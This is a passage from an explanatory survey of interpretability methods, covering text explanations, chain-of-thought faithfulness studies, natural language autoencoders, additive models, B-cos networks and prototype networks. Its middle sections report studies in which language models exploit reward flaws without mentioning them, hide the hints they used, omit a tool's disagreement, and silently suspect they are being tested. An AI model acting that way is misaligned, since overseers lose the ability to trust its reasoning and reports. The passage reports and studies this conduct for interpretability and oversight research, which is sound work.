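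The bird system of Hendricks and colleagues predicts the label before generating an explanation. Its loss rewards the text generator for reproducing the sentences that people wrote about each photograph, and for producing sentences from which a separate classifier can guess the species. The second part pushes the generator towards distinctive features, such as a black cheek patch. Neither part takes into account which features the bird classifier used.

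In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) pair the written explanation with a region of the image. When asked whether a meal is healthy, their system might answer no, add that it is a hot dog with many toppings, and highlight the hot dog. This system also predicts the answer first, then uses a second attention mechanism to weight parts of the image as it writes the explanation. The highlighted region therefore shows what influenced the explanation, which may differ from what influenced the answer.

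In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) compared choosing a label before writing an explanation with choosing it afterwards. They collected human explanations for about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One network chose the label first and then wrote an explanation for it, using shared layers trained on both tasks. Its labels were 83.96% accurate, almost the same as those of a network that gave no explanations. Another network wrote the explanation first, and a separate classifier then chose the label from the explanation alone, with 81.71% accuracy.

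The researchers then read explanations for 100 pairs that each system had labelled correctly. About 35% of the explanations were correct when the label came first and 64% when the explanation came first. But putting the explanation first lowered label accuracy by about two percentage points.

This is possible because a sentence's form can reveal the label. People tend to write "X implies Y" for implication and "someone cannot do X and Y at once" for contradiction. A classifier given only the human explanations predicted the right label for about 97% of them. A system can therefore choose the right sentence pattern, fill it with nonsense and still get the label right.

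### Learning to sound like a person

Training on human explanations directly rewards plausibility, because the loss is lowest when the network reproduces the sentence a person wrote. That person explained why the label is correct and knew nothing about the network.

In *e-SNLI*, a network's explanation can match the human one without describing how the network chose its label. The people who wrote the original sentences often used words like "sleeping" for contradictions, and a classifier that sees only the second sentence of each pair gets about two thirds of the labels right. Suppose the first sentence describes a man playing a guitar, the second is "a man is sleeping", and a network labels the pair a contradiction because of the word "sleeping". The human explanation is that a man can't play a guitar in his sleep. The network has a low loss if it learns to reproduce this explanation, but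 would have a high loss if it accurately reported that it relied on a single word.

Training on more human-written explanations would improve the wording but would not remove this incentive. A loss that rewards faithful explanations would require a record of what the network relied on, and producing that record is the problem the explanations were meant to solve.

### Tests that change the input

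Researchers can still detect unfaithful text explanations by changing the input and checking how the prediction and explanation change. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) insert a few words that change the prediction. If changing "a man plays a guitar" to "a man plays a broken guitar" flips the label, "broken" influenced the prediction, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. The test can wrongly flag an explanation that refers to the inserted word indirectly. Passing the test also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, because it can mention the word and still be inaccurate elsewhere.

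In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few solved multiple-choice questions before the real one. In the biased version, the correct option in every solved question was (A), and the models then chose (A) more often. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. This had a larger effect, and GPT-3.5's accuracy across 13 tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. They read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the source of the bias.

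In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They added hints to exam questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

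They also trained models in settings with a flaw that let a wrong answer earn a reward. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Such gaps persist in newer models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report three cases in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6:

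- The user asks for a random odd number, and a line of code in the instructions states that even numbers earn a reward. The model almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. Without that line, it always gives an odd one.
- A calculation tool returns 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reports 491 without mentioning that the tool disagreed, although its instructions require it to report results accurately.
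- The model's written calculation repeatedly arrives at 24, and it repeatedly gives the answer 48.

These are individual cases, so they don't show how often this happens. The first depends on details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. In the first two, the model left something out but did not give a false reason. The third is the clearest case because the answer contradicts the reasoning that is supposed to support it.

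### When the task requires the text

All the hints in these tests were easy to use. A model can adopt a professor's answer without writing anything, so its text can omit the hint. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that the text is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. They made the hints harder, so that using one took several steps of calculation. The models then generally wrote out these steps.

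In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed. On three of eight tasks, the reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% for algebra word problems.

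This reply is convincing for hard problems, but fewer problems count as hard as models improve. In the faulty calculation tool example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced the computation and found that Opus 4.6 had already worked out 491 while reading the question. A weaker model might have needed to write out the sum, and its text would then have shown where the answer came from. Even text that a model needs can be incomplete, because the model may write out the arithmetic but leave out why it chose to solve that problem.

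### Training for text that people can check

A reader may care more about whether an answer is right than about how the model reached it, and then needs text that can be checked. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, found that ordinary training can make text harder to check. When they rewarded a language model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems, its solutions became more accurate but harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging them.

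One method trains a large model, the prover, against a small one, the verifier. The prover is rewarded in one role for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in another for wrong solutions that it accepts. The verifier is then trained to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and the cycle repeats. Over several rounds, the solutions from the first role also became easier for people to check, although no people took part in the training.

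The model with the most checkable solutions gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest training two models, one to find the answer and another to explain it clearly. That would recover the accuracy, but the explanation would come from a model that did not find the answer. This is acceptable in mathematics, where a proof's validity does not depend on who found it. But a loan applicant who wants to know why a model refused the loan needs an account of that model's own computation.

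### Putting internal values into words

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe a model's internal values in text instead of asking the model to explain itself. As a language model reads, each layer represents the text so far as a list of numbers called an activation. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* page notes that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can directly check a description of it. The method therefore tests whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

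It uses two more language models, both adapted from the one under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reconstructor reads only z and produces a new list of numbers, AR(z). Training reduces the squared distance between the two lists:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, while the verbalizer learns by trial and error. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more probable. A penalty also keeps its descriptions close to its earlier writing.

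The verbalizer produced nonsense without initial training, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on another Claude model's summaries of the preceding text. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/L₀, where L is the models' error and L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. Training on the summaries alone gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

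A good reconstruction proves that the description contains information about the activation, but that information may not be in the description's plain meaning. The verbalizer and reconstructor are trained together for a shared reward, much like a selector and a predictor, so they could develop a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which rules out a code that depends on exact wording.

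However, a code made of false statements could survive translation. If the verbalizer always names the wrong king for a certain dynasty, the French version will too, and the reconstructor can still recover the dynasty. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found such codes in artificial tests where the researchers knew the truth. Pairs trained in the standard way consistently developed them, and two natural changes to the training failed to prevent them.

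Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often make false claims about the text the model has read, and that this does not improve with training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes are right more often than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim damages the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a single claim is true.

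Readers can compare an explanation's claims about the text with the text itself, but not its claims about what the model is planning or suspects. The Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* avoids calling even an implausible description of an activation false, because the activation might represent something unexpected.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also objects that the reconstructed activation is the state of a network that has processed a description inside a fixed prompt, which differs from the state of the original model processing the original text. A description may distinguish an activation from many others, as a name distinguishes a person, without showing how the model uses that activation.

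Interventions provide better evidence on that point. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of its activation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions of the description, and added the difference to the model's activation. In about half the attempts, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. In the odd-number case, changing "reward" to "penalty" made the model give odd numbers more often. The words in the description therefore corresponded, at least roughly, to something that influenced the output.

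The descriptions are still post-hoc explanations rather than built-in reasons, because the model computes its output whether or not anyone verbalizes its activations. They also take a lot of computing power. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

The descriptions have been most useful so far for suggesting what to investigate. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the answer began, and even before the message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples with questions translated into English but answers left in the original language.

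The method can also detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down. In 10 of 16 safety and ability tests, the descriptions indicated in more than 5% of transcripts that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. In seven of those ten tests, the model never mentioned this in its text. But in a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model's text mentioned the suspicion more often than the descriptions did. The researchers sampled only 50 words or word pieces per response, but even descriptions taken right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

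*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses tests with known answers, such as identifying the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. It compares what the model under study can state from the essay with what it can state from descriptions of its activations. This shows which knowledge only the activations reveal and which the model would have stated if asked directly.

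## Heat maps and curves that the network computes exactly

A designer can make a network's output a sum of contributions, one from each input feature or each region of an image. Curves or heat maps of these contributions then show the numbers that the network added up, so no second method has to estimate them. A written description of an activation, by contrast, can be wrong in its details because nothing ties its words to the network's arithmetic.

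### One curve per feature

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, apply this idea to tables of data by giving each feature its own small network:

logit = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K).

Each network f_i turns one number into another, so a single curve shows everything it does. The training program adjusts all the small networks together, then shifts each curve to average zero over the training data and adjusts the constant β to match. Otherwise, one curve could move up by 1 and another down by 1 without changing any prediction.

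The following example uses invented curves for the risk that a patient dies in intensive care, with β = −2.0.

| Feature | Patient's value | Height of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | +0.9 |
| Blood oxygen | low | +0.6 |
| Bilirubin | normal | −0.3 |

The logit is −2.0 + 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.31. If the age curve has a height of −0.4 at 50, a 50-year-old with the same blood values has a logit of −2.1 and a probability of 0.11. Changing the age from 80 to 50 lowers the logit by 1.3, whatever the patient's other values are. The three curves are a global explanation of the network, and their heights at one patient's values are a local explanation of that patient's prediction.

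As Agarwal and colleagues say, such curves describe exactly how the model computes a prediction, but they may still be wrong about patients. Ordinary small networks tend to learn smooth curves and miss sudden jumps in the data, so the researchers also tried units that multiply the input by e^w instead of w. With these units, a small change in the weight w can make the curve much steeper. On real intensive-care data, they produced jumpier curves but predicted deaths about as well as ordinary units, so a doctor can't tell from accuracy alone which curve is closer to the medical facts. To show the uncertainty, the researchers train several models, draw their curves on top of one another and shade the regions with the most data.

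A developer can also edit the model by changing a curve. In a model that predicts re-arrest in Broward County, Florida, the curve for race gave Black defendants a higher risk than white or Asian defendants. Agarwal and colleagues suggest setting this curve to zero after training. They advise against leaving race out of training, because the curves of correlated features could then absorb its effect. Those curves may absorb some of the effect anyway, so removing the race curve does not guarantee a fair model.

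### When two features matter together

A sum of single-feature curves can't represent an interaction. Suppose that two drugs are each safe alone but dangerous together. If F(a, b) is the logit with the first drug present or absent (a = 1 or 0) and the second likewise, an additive model requires

F(1,1) − F(1,0) = F(0,1) − F(0,0),

because the second drug adds the same amount whether or not the patient takes the first. If the three safe combinations all have a logit of −3, the dangerous one must have a logit of −3 too.

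The remedy is to add terms for pairs of features, which Gao and colleagues write as

F(x) = f₀ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j).

Adding a term that equals 4 when the patient takes both drugs, and 0 otherwise, solves the problem. A reader can inspect it as a coloured grid with one drug on each axis. But 20 features have 190 pairs, far too many to inspect, so an earlier tree-based method selects at most ten. Pair terms also create a new ambiguity, because moving part of the age curve into a grid for age and blood oxygen leaves every prediction unchanged. The designer therefore needs a rule for dividing the effect of age between the curve and the grid.

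The accuracy lost without pair terms depends on the task. For Californian house prices, where location depends on latitude and longitude together, the additive model had a typical error of 0.562, compared with 0.492 for an unrestricted network.

### Adding up evidence across an image

For photographs, *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) splits the sum by location in the last convolutional layer. One curve per pixel would be useless, because the brightness of a single pixel means little without its neighbours. The convolutional layer produces one grid of numbers per filter. The network averages each grid and feeds the averages into a linear layer.

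Let A_k(u) be the output of filter k at location u, N the number of locations, and w_ck the weight of filter k for class c. The logit is then

S_c = Σ_k w_ck · (1/N) Σ_u A_k(u) + b_c = (1/N) Σ_u [Σ_k w_ck A_k(u)] + b_c.

The two sums can change places because both steps are linear. The expression in square brackets gives one number per location, and these numbers form the class activation map. If a map with four locations has the values 6, 2, 0 and 0, it adds their average, 2, to the logit, and three quarters of that comes from the first location.

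Many modern image networks already end with an average and a linear layer, so producing the map does not reduce their accuracy. Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from older networks, which reduced classification accuracy by one to two percentage points.

The map is exact only for the network's last step. A location in the final layer can depend on much of the photograph, so a bright spot over a bird's head may reflect evidence from the wings or the background. The map is also coarse, and programs usually enlarge it to cover the photograph, which makes it look more precise than it is.

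*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, which remove the first problem. A BagNet is a standard network restricted so that each location in the final layer depends only on one patch of the image, for example 33 by 33 pixels. The network computes class scores for each patch separately and then averages them. A high score at one location on the map must therefore come from the pixels in the corresponding patch.

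With patches of this size, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. The maps also showed that some of the strongest evidence for the tench, a large fish, came from patches of fingers against a green background, because anglers often pose with their catch. BagNets can't use the arrangement of the patches, since averaging their scores gives the same result in any order. The score for each patch still comes from a deep network that nobody can interpret.

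### B-cos networks

B-cos networks extend the sum to individual pixels without limiting the network to small patches. An ordinary unit computes w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the weight and input vectors and θ is the angle between them. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, scale the weights to length 1, written ŵ, and multiply the result by a power of the cosine:

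output = (ŵ · x) × |cos θ|^(B−1).

For B = 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. For B = 2 and an input of length 10, a cosine of 0.9 gives 8.1 instead of 9, and a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.9 instead of 3. Inputs that match the weights poorly therefore have much less effect.

For any given input, the cosine is a fixed number, so the unit still computes a weighted sum, with weights ŵ |cos θ|^(B−1). A layer of such units multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrices of all the layers combine into one:

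logits = W_L(a_L) … W_2(a_2) W_1(x) x = W(x) x.

Here a_j is the input to layer j. Input value i contributes W(x)_ci · x_i to class c, and these contributions add up to the logit for class c.

Suppose a single unit has weights ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), B = 2 and input x = (4, 3). The weighted sum is 4.8 and the input has length 5, so the cosine is 0.96. The effective weights are (0.576, 0.768), and each input value contributes 2.30 to the output of 4.61.

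These contributions do not predict how the output changes when the input changes. If the first value drops from 4 to 0, the cosine falls to 0.8 and the output falls by 2.69 to 1.92. This drop is larger than the value's contribution of 2.30 because the effective weights also change. In a neural additive model, by contrast, the difference between two points on a curve always equals the effect of moving from one to the other.

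For a given input, a ReLU network's output equals a matrix times the input plus a constant, but the matrix is hard to read because it usually looks like noise. In a B-cos network, a unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and it reaches this limit only if the weights point in the same direction as the input. Training the network to give the right class a high logit therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in images of that class. When Böhle and colleagues took the network's matrix W(x) for an image x and drew the row for a class as a picture, it resembled the object.

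They also had to change how the network represents colour. A black pixel normally has the value 0 in all three colour channels, so it cannot contribute to a logit. They therefore give each pixel six values: red, green, blue, and 1 minus each of these.

### Accuracy and localisation

In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested the maps on grids of nine photographs, each of a different class. For each class, they measured the share of positive contributions that fell on the photograph of that class. An evenly spread map would score 11%. For vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine them using attention, they used grids of four, where an evenly spread map would score 25%.

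Integrated gradients, the post-hoc method used for comparison, averages derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the average by the pixel values. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, the change in percentage points from the ordinary version, and the localisation scores.

| Network | Accuracy | Change | B-cos map | Integrated gradients, same network | Integrated gradients, ordinary network |
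|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
| ConvNext-Tiny | 77.5% | −5.0 | 69.6% | 31.9% | 23.1% |
| Smallest transformer | 60.0% | −10.3 | 69.8% | 57.6% | 39.8% |
| Largest transformer with convolutional first layers | 77.8% | −0.1 | 87.3% | 57.4% | 42.0% |

The loss in accuracy ranges from almost nothing to ten percentage points. Böhle and colleagues point out that other researchers had carefully tuned the training procedure for ordinary ConvNext networks, so similar tuning might reduce that loss. In a small network for CIFAR-10 photographs, raising the exponent B from 1.25 to 2.5 improved localisation but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%.

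As a measure of faithfulness, the localisation test has a weakness: it assumes that the evidence for a class lies in the photograph of that class. If the network used something in a neighbouring photograph, an exact map would show this and score lower. The researchers also built the grids from photographs that the networks classified correctly and most confidently.

An exact map can also be hard to read. Some B-cos networks learned to use the edges of the image to add large positive contributions to every class, and then the object to subtract from the wrong classes. Their maps correctly highlighted the edges but showed little about the object. Subtracting the average map over all classes made the object visible, and a change to the training targets discouraged this behavior. Subtracting one class's map from another's gives the kind of contrast Lipton asks for.

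The maps can leave out terms that a network adds, which further limits the claim of exactness. Ordinary networks add constants, called biases, at many layers, and a map of pixel contributions doesn't include them. In some early versions with biases, the biases made up most of the difference between the two highest logits, so Böhle and colleagues removed them from the network. Vision transformers still add a learned code for each patch's position, and the maps don't include its contribution.

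The 2022 version took up to 60% longer to train and run than an ordinary network of the same size. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reduced the training needed by converting networks that were already trained. The converted networks were about as interpretable as B-cos networks trained from scratch and often more accurate. The method also worked for CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

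### Contributions of words and atoms

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT and two related language models into B-cos classifiers. Each token's contribution is the product of its input vector and the effective weights for the predicted class. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less on news topics and hate speech, and by 4.21 points on film reviews.

They tested the contributions by masking the most important tokens and scoring comprehensiveness, as in ERASER. On news topics, the B-cos contributions scored 64.2, while the best post-hoc method scored 52.2 on ordinary BERT and 58.0 on B-cos BERT. The second comparison is fairer because masking can change one network's predictions more than another's. Even in that comparison, the B-cos contributions scored higher on all three datasets. Computing them for 100 reviews took 0.08 seconds, about a ninth of the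 time taken by the fastest post-hoc method tested.

Higher values of B can make bias worse. Among posts containing the word "black", 49.0% were hateful. Ordinary BERT flagged 52.9% of them as hateful, B-cos BERT with B = 1.5 flagged 56.9%, and a version with B = 2.5 flagged 73.5%. The contributions make this dependence on a word easier to find for someone who checks for it. The experiments covered only classifiers, not models that write text.

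The newest version handles graphs, such as molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. In *B-cos GNNs*, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) built a test in which eight known atoms determine a molecule's class, and selected the eight atoms with the largest contributions. The overlap between the two sets, measured as shared atoms divided by all atoms in either set, averaged 0.96, compared with 0.83 for integrated gradients on an ordinary network. The F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and from 0.79 to 0.73 on two collections of real molecules, but rose from 0.86 to 0.93 on images of digits converted to graphs. Groß and colleagues acknowledge that overlap with the known atoms measures plausibility, and base their claim of faithfulness on the exact sum.

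### What randomisation tests can detect

The values in a post-hoc heat map based on plain derivatives need not add up to the network's output, so their sum can't guarantee that the map is accurate. The values from integrated gradients do add up to the difference between the logits of the real image and a blank one, but the method computes them from a series of faded images that the network didn't use to make its prediction.

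Besides the test with random weights, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) ran a second test in which they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about the classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

For handwritten digits, integrated gradients and the product of derivative and input, for example, still produced maps in which the digit was plainly visible, although the signs of many values had changed. The digit remains visible because the background pixels are 0. Any product with them is also 0, so the outline of the digit appears whatever the network has learned.

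B-cos maps are also products of weights and inputs, so a recognisable outline is weak evidence there too. The six-value colour code reduces this problem because no pixel is zero in every channel. Even in a B-cos network with random weights, the contributions would add up exactly to the logits, which would be meaningless. Randomisation tests can expose a map that doesn't depend on what the network learned, but passing them doesn't prove that a map is faithful.

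### The dispute over attention weights

Attention also computes a sum, Σ α_i v_i, where α_i is a weight and v_i a vector that the network calculates for each word i. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so many researchers displayed them as a heat map over the text.

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against treating attention weights as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation*. In the recurrent networks they tested, the weights often correlated poorly with derivatives and with the effect of leaving out a word. They also searched for very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction, and often found them. They reasoned that the original weights can't be the reason for an answer if the model would reach the same answer with its attention on other words.

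In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that this search doesn't show that any trained model would produce the new weights, because it picks them separately for every text and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. They also found that equal weights for all words worked just as well on some of the tasks, so attention contributed little there and those tasks could not show whether it explains predictions. On other tasks, they transferred the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. The learned weights helped this network more than weights trained to be misleading, so they contained information about which words matter. Finally, they argued that one prediction can have several explanations, so finding a second does not refute the first.

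The reply shows that attention weights can be informative, but not that they are faithful. Each word's contribution to the logit is its weight multiplied by the amount its vector would add at full weight. A word with a weight of 0.8 whose vector would add 0.1 contributes 0.08. Another word with a weight of 0.2 whose vector would add 3 contributes 0.6, but the heat map would highlight the first. In deeper layers, each vector also mixes information from many words, so it may no longer represent the word at its position.

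Later measurements support the critics on this narrower point. Attention weights are the same for every class, so they can't show why a model chose one class over another. In Wang and colleagues' tests on texts made by joining passages of different classes, attention scored 50% at matching each class to its passage, the same as guessing. A method that combines the attention weights of all layers scored 25% on the grids of four photographs, also the same as guessing. B-cos transformers keep attention but include the vectors and all the other layers in the sum.

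### Where the evidence lies and what it is

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations that locate regions of an image from explanations that name semantic concepts. Exact heat maps belong to the first kind. They can show exactly how much the warbler's head added to the logit but, like the derivative map, not which features of the head mattered. A neural additive model avoids this problem only because its features already have names.

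The molecule test has the same limitation. The class depends on which halogen atoms are present and on their relative positions, which only the bonds encode. The map assigns contributions to atoms, so it can highlight the right eight atoms without showing that their arrangement mattered.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a basketball photograph that a B-cos network classified as volleyball. The heat maps for the two classes did not make clear why. The researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder into the network, so that the later layers received only a combination of features from the autoencoder's dictionary. The logit is then a sum of contributions from these features, and each feature's activation is a sum of contributions from pixels. On ImageNet, this lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points compared with the original B-cos networks.

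In the basketball photograph, features for balls, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs all contributed to both classes, which explains the confusion better than a bright region does. The researchers named these features themselves. An automatic method gave the first two the same names, but called the feature for people in shirts "rugby" and the one for limbs "flexible".

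## Prototypes: comparing parts of an image with training examples

Like an exact heat map, a prototype network shows where the evidence for a class lies, but it also shows a matching patch from a training photograph. Most such networks derive from ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That*.

### From a photograph to a species score

ProtoPNet classifies a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in five steps:

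1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 locations and describe each location by a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network computes the squared distance, d², between every prototype and every location.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
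5. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up to get a logit for each species.

A distance of zero gives the highest possible score, log(1/ε), and the score approaches zero as the distance grows. With ten prototypes for each of 200 species, the network computes 98,000 distances per photograph.

The example below has two species with two prototypes each. The distances are invented, and ε is 0.0001.

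| Prototype | Squared distance to the nearest location | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky warbler, head | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| Kentucky warbler, breast | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| Hooded warbler, head | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| Hooded warbler, breast | 0.06 | 2.87 |

If each prototype counts only towards its own species, with a weight of 1, the logits are 6.97 for the Kentucky warbler and 4.48 for the hooded warbler. The softmax function turns these into a probability of 0.92 for the Kentucky warbler. The choice between the two labels depends mainly on the heads, which account for 2.32 of the difference of 2.49. The breasts account for only 0.17, because both species have yellow underparts.

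### Clustering, separation and projection

Training has three stages. In the first, the program adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, using the loss

L = L_label + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep.

L_label is the usual penalty for a wrong label. The clustering term, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any location in an image and any prototype of the right species, averaged over the training images. The separation term, Sep, is minus the same average for prototypes of the wrong species. Lowering the loss therefore pulls some part of each bird towards a prototype of its own species and pushes every part away from the prototypes of other species.

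For the warbler above, Clst is 0.02 and Sep is −0.06. The second value comes from the hooded warbler's breast prototype, which is almost as close to the photograph as the closest Kentucky warbler prototype is. Training would push this prototype and the photograph apart, so that the prototype comes to represent something Kentucky warblers lack. The final layer's weights stay fixed during this stage, at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and any other species.

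After the first stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that may match no real picture. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest representation of a location in the training photographs of its species, so the reader can see the photograph that the numbers came from. Chen and colleagues prove that projection can't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move little and the gap between the two highest logits is large enough. With ten prototypes per species, that gap must be about 14 or more, so the theorem doesn't cover close decisions.

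The third stage adjusts the final weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero. Without it, explanations would rely heavily on reasoning such as "this is a Kentucky warbler because it doesn't look like a sparrow".

Chen and colleagues compared six standard networks with and without prototypes on cropped bird photographs. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.5 percentage points to a gain of 2.9. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes.

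### Fewer and clearer prototypes

A full explanation of one prediction contains 2,000 comparisons, many of which are redundant. Zhu, Fan and colleagues note in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that prototypes usually repeat the same concepts. Two early remedies were ProtoPShare, which merges similar prototypes after training, and ProtoPool, which lets species share prototypes from the start.

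Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, put the prototypes in a soft decision tree called ProtoTree. Each node tests for one image part, rather than testing a weighted sum of pixels as in Frosst and Hinton's tree. The probability of going right is exp(−d), where d is the distance between the node's prototype and the best-matching location in the image, so a distance of 0.1 gives 0.90 and a distance of 2 gives 0.14. The absence of a part can also count as evidence. For example, one path identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye.

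After training, the program removes branches whose leaves barely favour any species, which cuts the tree from 511 prototypes to about 202. Projection then changes accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points. The most probable path, which has 8.3 prototypes on average, gives the same label as the whole tree for 99.9% of test photographs. The prototypes near the top are sometimes hard to interpret, because each must divide many species into two groups.

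*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different problem, which is that one prototype can match things that look nothing alike to a person. The paper's example is a set of drawings of children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. Because ProtoPNet's loss rewards prototypes for matching images of the same class, a single prototype could come to represent both the sun and the dog, and the network would still classify every picture correctly.

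PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it learns the classes. It makes two versions of each training image, altered slightly enough that a person would still consider them alike. At each location, a softmax gives the prototypes scores that add up to 1, and z′ and z″ are the lists of scores for the two versions. The loss is −log(z′ · z″), averaged over locations. If both versions give one prototype 0.9 and another 0.1 at a location, the product is 0.82 and the loss there is 0.20. The loss is zero only if both versions give the same prototype the full score of 1. A second loss term encourages every prototype to appear somewhere in each batch of images, because otherwise one prototype could match everything.

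The network then learns which prototypes count towards which class. The weights can't be negative, and most become zero. If an image contains no relevant prototype, all the class scores stay near zero and the network can abstain. Nauta and colleagues tested this with a network trained on cats and dogs. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the pet photographs, it also accepted 12.9% of bird photographs and 0.9% of car photographs.

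They also measured purity, which is how often the ten patches that best match a prototype show the same body part. The table gives their comparison on birds.

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes per prediction | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 46% |
| ProtoPShare | 74.7% | 400 | 400 | 43% |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 202 | 202 | 36% |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 202 | 8.3 | 14% |
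| PIP-Net (ResNet-50) | 82.0% | 731 | 12 | 65% |
| PIP-Net (ConvNeXt) | 84.3% | 495 | 10 | 93% |

ProtoTree has the shortest explanations but the lowest purity, so having few prototypes doesn't make them easy to understand. The compared models also use different encoders, the pretrained networks that turn pixels into features. ProtoTree's encoder had been trained on photographs of plants and animals, which may explain part of ProtoTree's lead over ProtoPNet. Changing only the encoder raised PIP-Net's purity from 65% to 93%.

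PIP-Net also detects only whether a part is present, not how many times it appears. On 158 classes of everyday images, it reached 85% accuracy, compared with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes without a clear meaning, and proposes adjusting them interactively.

### Transformers and fixed prototypes

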